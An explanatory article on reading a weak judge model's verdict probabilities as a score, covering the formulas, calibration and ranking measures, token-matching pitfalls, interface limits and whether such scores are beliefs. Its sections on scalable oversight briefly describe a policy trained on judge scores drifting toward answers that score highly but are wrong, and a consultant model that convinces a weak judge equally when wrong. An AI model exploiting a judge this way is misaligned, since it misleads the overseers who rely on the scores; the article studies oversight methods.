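# Judge scores from token log-probabilities as a measure of a weak model's belief that an answer is correct

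## The score, the weak judge and the measures used to check it

A judge score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers show a language model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compute the score from the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. This calculation alone doesn't show whether the score measures the model's belief, though many people read a score of 0.84 as an 84% degree of belief that the answer is correct.

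A proposer model answers a question, and a judge model estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. The judge is weak if it is less capable at the task than the proposer. For example, a small model might score a large model's solution to a hard mathematics problem that the small model could not have solved. In real use, a judge is needed because nobody has the correct answer to check the solution against. In experiments, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, withhold the answer key from the judge, and later compare its scores with the key. Their findings may not carry over to questions without a key.

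Researchers use weak judges for two reasons. First, people may soon have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model judging a stronger one can stand in for them, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Second, large judges can be too expensive for reinforcement learning, which can require a verdict on every item of a marking scheme for every response. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines judges as small as 0.6 billion parameters.

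The score predates both of these papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models judge whether their own answers were true or false, and called the probability of "true" P(True). They also found that judges of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, so a weak judge has a harder task when the proposer is strong.

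### From tokens to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

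Suppose a judge reads a question, a proposed answer and a request to reply "Yes" or "No". Its logit for "Yes" is 4.00 and its logit for "No" is 2.32. Exponentiating these gives 54.60 and 10.18. If the exponentiated logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary add up to 3.45, the total is 68.23. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.80, "No" has 0.15, and the remaining 0.05 is on tokens that aren't verdicts.

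Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.22 and that of 0.15 is −1.90. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means an even chance, and −4.6 means one in a hundred. Software uses logarithms because the probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below 1, which soon becomes too small to handle. Adding the logarithms avoids this problem.

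The basic judge score compares the two verdict tokens and ignores everything else:

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

In the example, the score is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. The division splits the remaining 0.05 between the verdicts in proportion to their probabilities, as if the judge had been forced to choose. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses the same formula but adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, which is one of several variations in how researchers compute the score.

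There is a second way to write the formula, and papers switch between the two without comment. Divide the top and the bottom by P(Yes):

s = 1 / (1 + P(No)/P(Yes))

The ratio P(No)/P(Yes) equals exp(log P(No) − log P(Yes)). Writing d for the difference log P(Yes) − log P(No), the score becomes

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic function of d, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. Xie and colleagues define their version of the score as this function. In the example, d is −0.22 − (−1.90) = 1.68, exp(−1.68) is 0.186, and 1/1.186 is again 0.84. The softmax total cancels out of d, so d also equals the difference between the two logits, 4.00 − 2.32.

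Because the score is an S-shaped function of d, the same increase in d changes the score less when d is already large. Raising d from 0 to 1.68 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.84, but raising it from 5 to 6.68 moves the score only from 0.993 to 0.999. When a judge's gaps are large, its scores cluster near 0 and 1.

The score keeps much more information than the verdict. A judge with a score of 0.51 and a judge with a score of 0.99 will both print "Yes" if they print their more likely token, so their verdicts don't show the difference.

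### The proposer's own probabilities

It is easy to mistake the proposer's token log-probabilities for the judge's. The proposer gives a probability to each token as it writes its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can both answer the same question. The proposer has to divide its probability among such phrasings, so each one can have a low probability even when the proposer gives almost none to any other answer.

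An answer's total probability also falls as the answer gets longer. An answer of five tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.59, and an answer of twenty such tokens has 0.12. The usual remedy is to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens, one of the corrections that *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) applies when scoring sentences. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) treats the average probability of the answer's tokens as a separate baseline from P(True), which prompts the model to judge the finished answer.

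The judge score avoids both problems because it concerns one short verdict on an existing text. It requires only the judge's log-probabilities, so it works whoever wrote the text, including a proposer whose own probabilities are unavailable.

### Measures of a good score

Suppose we want to check how good a judge's scores are on ten answers, six of which are correct. The judge gives 0.9 to five answers, four of them correct, and 0.3 to the other five, two of them correct.

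A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The judge in the example is slightly miscalibrated, since 80% of the answers it scored 0.9 were correct, and 40% of those it scored 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighting each bin by its size. Here that is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, and a calibrated judge would have 0. The result depends somewhat on the bins. Guo and colleagues make them equally wide, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

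The Brier score is calculated by taking the squared difference between the judge's score and the truth for each answer separately, then averaging. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A judge's score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a score of 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21. Lower is better, and a judge that gives every answer 0.5 gets 0.25.

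The log score is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual outcome. (Some papers flip the sign, so that higher is better.) A judge score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, and the average penalty for the ten answers is 0.62. Under both the log score and the Brier score, a judge gets the lowest expected penalty by giving the true probability. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A judge score of 0.99 on a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no upper limit. A judge whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 can therefore have a tolerable Brier score but a terrible log score.

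AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers, regardless of scale. It is an average over every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower, and one half if they tie. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

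If the judge instead gives every answer a score of 0.6, and 60% of the answers are correct, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, so its scores can't be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A judge can also rank answers perfectly and be poorly calibrated. For example, one that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even though its scores for the wrong answers are far too high.

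| Judge, with 60% of answers correct | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.3, as in the example | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.98 if wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The judge with the perfect ranking has the worst Brier score of the three because its calibration error outweighs its credit for separating correct from incorrect answers. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus this credit (the resolution), plus a term that depends only on the share of correct answers. For the first judge, this is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. The constant judge's score is just the last term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. This term shrinks as the proposer improves. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, a judge that always gives a score of 0.95 has a Brier score below 0.05.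 A weak judge's low Brier score may therefore reflect a strong proposer more than the judge's own ability, so it should be compared with the constant judge's score.

Real data also show that scores with a low ECE can be of little use for selecting correct answers. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a model of 2 billion parameters answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension, and 81% of its answers were correct. When they asked the model in a separate call to grade its own answers, the grades had an ECE of only 0.07, but they took just 13 distinct values and had an AUROC of 0.72. A threshold that kept the accepted answers at least 90% correct accepted only 0.5% of all answers. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, had a higher ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88,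 and it accepted 85.5% of answers at the same target. The average log-probability of the answer's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.80, which fell to 0.64 when the average included the surrounding format and explanation. The model generated its grades as numbers and was grading its own answers, so these results don't indicate how well a weak judge's token probabilities would perform.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so one can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies. Rescaling can't, however, distinguish between answers that the judge scores alike. Alves and Vermeersch rescaled their probe's scores with Platt scaling, which refits the logistic curve using two adjustable numbers. This reduced the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. A simpler method divides the logits by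 a single number, the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of models trained on human feedback. For the judge with d = 1.68, this temperature would change a score of 0.84 to 0.66.

Choosing the adjustment requires answers whose correctness is already known, and a weak judge is most needed where those are scarce. One can fit the correction on easier or older questions, but it may not transfer to the new ones. On six datasets not used in its training, Alves and Vermeersch's probe kept most of its discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the share of correct answers among those it passed at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 95% to 88%. Part of that drop occurred because the model answered a smaller share of the new questions correctly, which a user without an answer key would not know either.

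### What the score is for

How much calibration matters depends on the use. The simplest use is to rank several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. Gulati and Wunder rank answers across questions and pick out the lowest-scoring ones for a person to check or the model to attempt again, as many as the budget covers. Miscalibration does no harm in these two uses because only the order of the scores counts. It does matter for a rule such as "release everything above 0.9", which relies on the number itself. The score can also be a reward for training the proposer, which is then called the policy. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the judge scores highly, even if they are wrong. Xie and colleagues compared log-probability scores with a probe for this purpose and trained their policy on the probe. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the probe agreed far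 better with a larger model's verdicts on science answers (0.835 against 0.449 on macro-F1, which weights both verdicts equally). The last use is to compare oversight protocols, the procedures by which a judge gets help before deciding. The same judge gets the same questions under two protocols, and the comparison shows which protocol leaves correct answers with higher scores and wrong answers with lower ones.

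Two protocols are common in that last kind of work. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides after reading the exchange. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Kenton and colleagues compared the two on nine tasks by counting correct verdicts rather than using scores. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also made most judges more accurate than they were when answering alone if the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, the judge was about as convinced by a consultant who was wrong as by one who was right. Kenton and colleagues therefore warned that training on a weak judge's verdicts in consultancy could amplify the consultant's errors.

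## How the score is read from the judge's tokens

To get a judge score, researchers end the prompt where the verdict should begin and read the judge's probabilities for the next token. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark of harmful behavior in fine-tuned models, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) told their judges to answer with only one token. The judge doesn't have to write that token, since it computes the probabilities before choosing one.

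For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues (2022) offered the model two options, (A) True and (B) False, and used the probability it gave to the first. A model may lean towards the letter A whatever it stands for, so swapping the options could change the score. In *ReGround*, Basch, Qu and Gurevych (2026) instead asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a passage of a scientific paper was relevant to a reviewer's comment, and ranked the passages by the resulting scores.

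The same verdict can correspond to several tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually separate entries in the vocabulary, and a judge can divide its probability among them. Suppose the 0.80 for "Yes" in the earlier example is really 0.45 on "Yes" and 0.35 on "yes", while the 0.15 for "No" is all on one spelling. A program that counts only "Yes" and "No" computes 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. Adding up the spellings first gives the correct score of 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. The program has to add probabilities, not log-probabilities, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. Adding the log-probabilities for "Yes" and "yes" would give −0.80 − 1.05 = −1.85, which is a probability of 0.16 instead of 0.80.

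*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that rate answers about images. It strips leading spaces and tokenizer markers before looking for a match. Stripping doesn't help if the tokenizer splits the verdict word. If "Incorrect" becomes "In" and "correct", the first token could also be the start of "In this solution". Short common words such as "Yes" and "No" are safer.

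Reading the probabilities can also recover a verdict when a judge fails to print one. Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on a set of marking criteria, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. When a judge with 0.6 billion parameters printed its verdicts, it agreed with 37% of the labels, weighted by the importance of each criterion. When they instead took the more probable of "Yes" and "No", agreement rose to 58%. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 89% and 91%. Printed replies with no recognizable verdict counted as invalid, so some of the small judge's improvement may come from avoiding invalid replies rather than from better judgment.

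### Probability on other tokens

Dividing by P(Yes) + P(No) discards the probability on all other tokens, and the score doesn't show how much was discarded. A judge that puts 0.76 on "Yes" and 0.19 on "No" gives a score of 0.80. So does a judge that puts 0.04 on "Yes" and 0.01 on "No", although 95% of its probability is on other tokens.

The second judge may be about to write an explanation that starts with "The" or "Let". Suppose it does this 95% of the time and accepts the answer after one in ten explanations. Its overall probability of accepting is then 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135, far below its score of 0.80. The score describes only the rare replies that skip the explanation, and there is no reason to expect those replies to be typical.

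Domingues and colleagues use judges that either rate a response from 0 to 100 or reply with a refusal token, which means that the response declined the request. If the numbers and the refusal token together have less than 0.25 of the probability, the researchers exclude the response from the main analysis and report it separately. If the refusal token has more probability than all the numbers combined, they record a refusal. Otherwise, they compute the score from the numbers alone.

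Among about 252,000 responses from an earlier run, Domingues and colleagues counted 20,935 (8%) that had most of the probability on tokens other than numbers, though they could still read a score. Another 1,433 had no usable probability on the numbers. The threshold of 0.25 is also lenient, since a response can pass with almost three quarters of the probability on tokens other than numbers. If a paper reports only the renormalized scores, readers can't tell how often this happened.

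### From a rating to a score

Some judges give a rating on a scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A common way to turn the rating into a finer score is to multiply each possible rating by its probability and add up the results. This method comes from G-Eval (Liu and colleagues, 2023), which grades summaries and chatbot replies. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) also uses it.

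Suppose a judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.18, 0.50 and 0.15. The remaining 0.10 is on tokens that aren't ratings. The weighted sum is

1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.18 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.41

The five ratings have a total probability of 0.90, so dividing their probability-weighted sum, 3.41, by 0.90 gives a mean rating of 3.79. Subtracting the lowest rating and dividing by the length of the scale converts this to a score between 0 and 1, (3.79 − 1) / 4 = 0.70. Without the division by 0.90, the score would be 0.60, because the missing probability would count as a rating of zero. Using only the most likely rating, 4, would give 0.75 for this answer and for every other answer whose most likely rating is 4, while the weighted mean can give those answers different scores.

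The 0.70 is a position on a scale of quality, not a probability that the answer is correct. The score is 0.50 both when a judge puts all its probability on 3, a mediocre rating, and when it puts half on 1 and half on 5, the worst and best ratings.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping all five log-probabilities. They train a small network to convert them into a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 0.99 of its probability on one rating in 83% of cases, compared with 26% for LLaVA-Critic, an open judge with 7 billion parameters, but Gemini's ranges were still narrower, at 2.85 points against 3.05. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the tiny probabilities on the other ratings still carry information. This may be right, but Gemini's ratings also correlated best with the human ones, which could explain some of the difference. Ranges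 of almost 3 points also do little to narrow down the human rating, because the whole scale spans only 4 points.

The scale also has to suit the tokenizer. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 100. Qwen and Gemma models split 85 into "8" and "5", so a first token of "8" could be a rating of 8 or the beginning of 85. Domingues and colleagues restrict such models to a scale of 0 to 9.

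Models are also biased toward some numbers, whatever they are rating. Asato and colleagues measured this bias by asking five open models for random numbers. If a model picks 4 with probability 0.40 when there are five options, it picks 4 twice as often as it would in a fair choice. The correction is the logarithm of the fair probability minus the logarithm of the actual one, here log(0.20) − log(0.40) = −0.69. They multiply the correction by a strength and add the result to the logit of that number. They tune the strength on examples with known ratings. At a strength of 1, the correction halves the weight of 4 relative to a number without bias.

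When the request for random numbers included a description of the rating task, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.34 to 0.38. For the similarity of two sentences, the average rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the average barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138.

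A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" can have a similar bias towards one of the words. Correcting this bias would add the same constant to d, the difference between the two log-probabilities, for every answer. That could improve the calibration of the scores but would not change their order. With five ratings, the same kind of correction can change the order, because its effect on an answer's score depends on how the probability is distributed across the ratings.

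### Verdicts missing from the list

A researcher who runs an open model can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, often the top 20. One of the verdicts may not be among them, in which case the researcher needs a rule for assigning it a probability.

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models label texts 1 or 0 according to whether a moral value was relevant, and used the probability of "1" as the score. For example, log-probabilities of −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "0" convert to probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, so the score is 0.70. If the opposite label was missing from the top 20 tokens, they gave the printed label a probability of 1. It is easy to reverse the score in this case. In one of their own examples, the printed label is 0 and "1" is not in the top 20. They give the score as 1.0, but their formula gives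 0.

Kumar and colleagues assigned a missing rating a fixed probability of 10^-5 (a log-probability of −11.5). Another option is to return 0.5 whenever a verdict is missing, which treats the reading as uninformative.

These rules can be compared with the upper limit set by the list, since a missing token can't be more likely than the last token listed. The table applies each rule to two judges whose lists contain "Yes" but not "No". One judge is confident, and the other is probably about to write an explanation.

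| Rule for the missing "No" | "Yes" at 0.90, last entry at 0.001 | "Yes" at 0.02, last entry at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight on "Yes" | 1 | 1 |
| Floor of 10^-5 | 0.99999 | 0.9995 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores the list allows | 0.999 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |

For the confident judge, the first two rules are almost exactly right and the neutral score is badly wrong. For the other judge, the first two rules give a score near 1, even though the true score could be as low as 0.80. It is better to discard this reading, because "Yes" has only 0.02 of the probability. If both verdicts are missing, the floor gives them equal probabilities, so its score is also 0.5, and the full-weight rule cannot produce a score.

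The choice of rule can dominate some measures of score quality. If the confident judge is wrong, the log score penalty is 0.69 under the neutral rule, 11.4 under the floor and infinite under the full-weight rule. Under the full-weight rule, a single such error makes the dataset's average penalty infinite. That rule also gives all of these confidently judged answers a score of exactly 1, so they tie in a ranking.

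The rule barely mattered in Kumar and colleagues' study. Fewer than 0.5% of Gemini's readings had a rating missing from the list, and changing the floor to a log-probability of −9 or −15 had no measurable effect on the results. The prompt asked for one of five digits, so a list of 20 could easily include them all. Verdicts are missing more often when lists are shorter or replies are messier. The later comparison of three open models judging mathematics answers measures the effects of list length and token matching.

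### Judges that reason first

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The program then has to find the verdict token in a long text that may contain other candidates, such as the "2" in "Step 2". Kumar and colleagues asked their judges to finish with "Score:" and a digit from 1 to 5, and they search for that digit in three stages:

1. Look for "Score:" and take the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. This works for at least 95% of the outputs of Gemini and LLaVA-Critic.
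2. If "Score:" is missing, look for the word "score" or "rating" with a digit shortly after it.
3. If that fails too, go backwards from the end of the text and take the last digit from 1 to 5. About 1% of the outputs of Phi-4, a reasoning model of 15 billion parameters, require this.

A manual check of 100 outputs from each judge found no errors, but with a sample that size, up to about 3% of a judge's scores could still be misread. The last stage is the riskiest, since "I would give this four out of 5" at the end of a judge's output would be read as a 5.

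Even at the right token, the judge's probabilities depend on everything it has written so far. If its reasoning ends with "so the final step is invalid", the judge will almost certainly continue with "No", even if it could easily have reasoned to the opposite conclusion. The score then measures how well the verdict follows from this particular reasoning.

The fuller quantity is the judge's probability of accepting the answer across all the reasoning it might have written. If P(r) is the probability of a reasoning path r, and s(r) is the score after that path, it is

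P(accept) = sum over all paths r of P(r) × s(r)

Suppose three quarters of a judge's paths end in approval with a score of 0.99, and the rest end in rejection with a score of 0.01. The average score is 0.745, but a researcher who reads one path will see either 0.99 or 0.01. Kumar and colleagues had their open judges choose the most likely token at every step, which produces the same path each time. Repeating the run would therefore not show that other paths give different scores.

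Nobody can add up all possible paths, but one can sample a few and count the verdicts. The fraction that accept the answer is the vote share, and on average it equals the probability of accepting. Its standard error with n independent votes is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate. With 8 votes and a true rate of 0.75, this is √(0.1875 / 8), or about 0.15. The vote share will be 0.5 or lower about 11% of the time, so a judge that usually accepts an answer can easily look undecided or opposed. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 votes.

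Vote shares of 0 and 1 can overstate the judge's certainty. If a judge accepts an answer 90% of the time, it will accept it in all eight of eight votes 43% of the time. This noise also affects what a policy learns when vote share is its reward, which the later section on training a stronger model covers.

Averaging the token scores of the sampled paths uses more information than counting their verdicts. If the scores are 0.9 on three quarters of the paths and 0.3 on the rest, the true rate is again 0.75, and the average of eight scores has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for counting eight verdicts. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.01, averaging gains almost nothing, because each score is already close to a verdict of 1 or 0.

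Vote share also depends on the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before the judge picks a token. For the judge with a score of 0.84 that gives its verdict without reasoning, the vote share at a temperature of 1 approaches 0.84 as votes accumulate. At 0.2, d grows from 1.68 to 8.4, and the vote share approaches 0.9998. At 0, the judge always gives the same verdict. A vote share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state the temperature.

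Letting the judge reason doesn't necessarily improve its scores. Basch and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters, one that reasons first and one that answers directly, and used the same scoring formula for both. They measured ranking quality by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, scaled here to run from 0 to 100. On paragraphs, the reasoning version got 25.4 and the direct version got 33.0. The reasoning version also did worse on sections, table captions and figure captions. The two versions differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause. But it could have contributed, because scores read from a single reasoning path tend to crowd near 0 and 1, which would make it hard to rank dozens of passages.

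Domingues and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only judges that have no reasoning mode or whose reasoning they can switch off.

### What the interfaces return

Domingues and colleagues' requirements ruled out most of OpenAI's newer models. When they compared possible judges in 2026, the base GPT-5 models returned no log-probabilities for their requests at any reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra rejected the requests. Models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 returned at most five tokens per position, down from twenty in the previous generation. The table also shows what models returned in the other studies.

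| Judge | Log-probabilities returned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic, Phi-4 (run locally) | Whole vocabulary | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B (run locally) | Whole vocabulary | Domingues and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top 20 | Kumar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Top 20 | Domingues and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Top 5 at most | Domingues and colleagues |
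| Base GPT-5 models, GPT-6 Astra | None | Domingues and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 (official interface) | −9999 for every token | Chen and colleagues |

These results come from each team's own requests, and providers can change their interfaces at any time. DeepSeek's result, for instance, dates from 2025. A value of −9999 is more dangerous than a rejected request because a program can process it without raising an error. It corresponds to a probability of zero, and Chen and colleagues noticed that every label came out as exactly 0 or 1.

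Five tokens can be enough for a yes-or-no verdict. Basch and colleagues scored passages this way with GPT-5.1, which ranked paragraphs better than any other model they tried, although they tested it on only half of the data to save money. Five tokens are too few for a scale of 0 to 100. Domingues and colleagues found that the list sometimes contained only the refusal token. They couldn't tell whether the model had really refused or the interface had cut off its numerical ratings, so they excluded all nine of the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 models they had considered and chose GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

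These limits matter less for weak judges than for strong ones, because a weak judge is often a small open model, and anyone who runs it locally can read its whole token distribution. But if researchers want to compare a weak judge's scores with those of a frontier model whose interface returns no log-probabilities, they have to sample repeated verdicts from the frontier model, using one call per vote, or ask it to state a probability in words.

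## Whether the score is a belief

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.84 that an answer is correct is fairly sure of it but wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong. A judge score of 0.84 looks like a credence and might be one. It might instead be a measurement that tends to be higher for correct answers, whether or not the judge believes anything, or only a forecast of the next word.

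Whether the score is a belief or only a measurement affects how far one can trust a weak judge on questions without an answer key. A person who believes that a proof is wrong will reject it however they are asked, will change their mind if they see good evidence, and won't rely on the proof in their own work. If the score is a belief, it should behave in roughly the same way, even on new questions. Otherwise, someone has to check it again on each new kind of question.

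### Credence, measurement or forecast

Researchers often describe models as confident or unsure. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers usually mean this literally. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, wanted AI systems to evaluate their own confidence faithfully as part of being honest, which makes little sense unless the systems have confidence to evaluate. The best argument that models have confidence is that it would explain their success. A model that keeps track of which claims are true can answer questions better, and probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive because activations can carry information about truth without working as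 credences.

Even if a judge has credences, its score may not equal them. Keeling and Street reject a rule that equates a model's credence with the judge score, counting synonyms of "Yes" and "No" as well, because the rule ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. A judge can have a score of 0.80 even when its most likely reply is "unsure". Including these words would require a way to combine, say, a probability of 0.70 on "Yes" with 0.12 on "probably", and there is no obvious one. Telling the judge to use only "Yes" or "No" hides this problem but doesn't solve it. A defender of the credence reading can still treat the score as imperfect evidence of a credence, much like a person's reply to a survey.

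The measurement reading makes no claim about belief. On this reading, a judge score could help to rank answers as a barometer helps to predict rain. Keeling and Street think this is the wrong account of what researchers mean, because a model could give calibrated numbers just by imitating a calibrated person, and researchers who want honest models care whether it is doing that. Their objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank answers. But the measurement reading gives little reason to expect the score to work on unfamiliar questions. We know that a barometer set at sea level is inaccurate on a mountain only because we understand what a barometer measures.

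The forecast reading relies on the score being computed from next-token probabilities, which a model learns in pre-training by predicting how text continues. If most worked solutions followed by "Is this correct?" are correct, a judge could put 0.9 on "Yes" without examining the solution. This reading also accounts for why scores depend on the wording of the prompt, which the credence reading has trouble explaining. It needs a small change for chat models. Developers train them further on people's ratings of their replies, so their probabilities forecast their own next word rather than the next word of ordinary text.

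Some critics argue that a system that only predicts sequences can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that next-word training prevents a model from representing the world. As I read them, these replies show only that a judge could track the truth, not that any particular judge does. A judge may well forecast "Yes" because it has worked out that the answer is correct, in which case the forecast and credence readings of its score are both right.

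Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something in a model a belief: it should be accurate, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use it to generate its output. Each is a matter of degree. They apply the standards to representations inside the model because they doubt that behavior alone reveals stable beliefs, but one can run similar tests on judge scores.

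### Scores for an answer and its negation

A judge can score separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. If both scores are credences that obey the laws of probability, they must sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, which sum to 1.3.

If a judge's scores for "correct" and "incorrect" don't sum to 1, it could be made to lose money by treating them as fair prices for bets. Suppose the scores are 0.7 and 0.6. The judge would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is correct, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it is incorrect. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the judge loses $0.30 either way. If the scores were 0.3 and 0.4, it would lose the same amount by selling both tickets. The guaranteed loss on each pair of bets is the distance between the sum of the scores and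 1. The same inconsistency affects verdicts, even when no bets are made. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge that gives 0.7 and 0.6 accepts the answer if asked whether it is correct and rejects it if asked whether it is incorrect.

Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels (for example, one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither). For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They computed its scores from its first-token probabilities for "yes" and "no", and also asked it to state its probabilities as text. For comparison, they tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text.

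| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both scores on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |

The first-token scores did very badly. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and two random numbers between 0 and 1 would miss that sum by 0.33 on average. Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. It was no more coherent where it was more confident. The word "not" can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen also gave the negation too little probability when the question listed the other two labels instead of using "not". The questions were about labels rather than a proposer's answers, but the scores came from the same formula as a judge score.

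A different kind of judge was much more coherent. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) had two models state how much support a text expressed for a claim and for its negation. Across 40 pairs of claims, the sum of the two numbers differed from 1 by 0.029 on average. Judging how strongly a text supports a claim is probably easier than deciding whether the claim is true, so the result doesn't show that stated probabilities are always coherent.

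The law of total probability provides another test. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to a lemma in a proof being true, 0.9 to the answer being correct if the lemma is true, and 0.2 to the answer being correct if the lemma is false. Its score for the answer should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that their coherence varied by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence on an item was also a sign that the model was wrong about it. This is useful even on the measurement reading, because detecting incoherence doesn't require an answer key.

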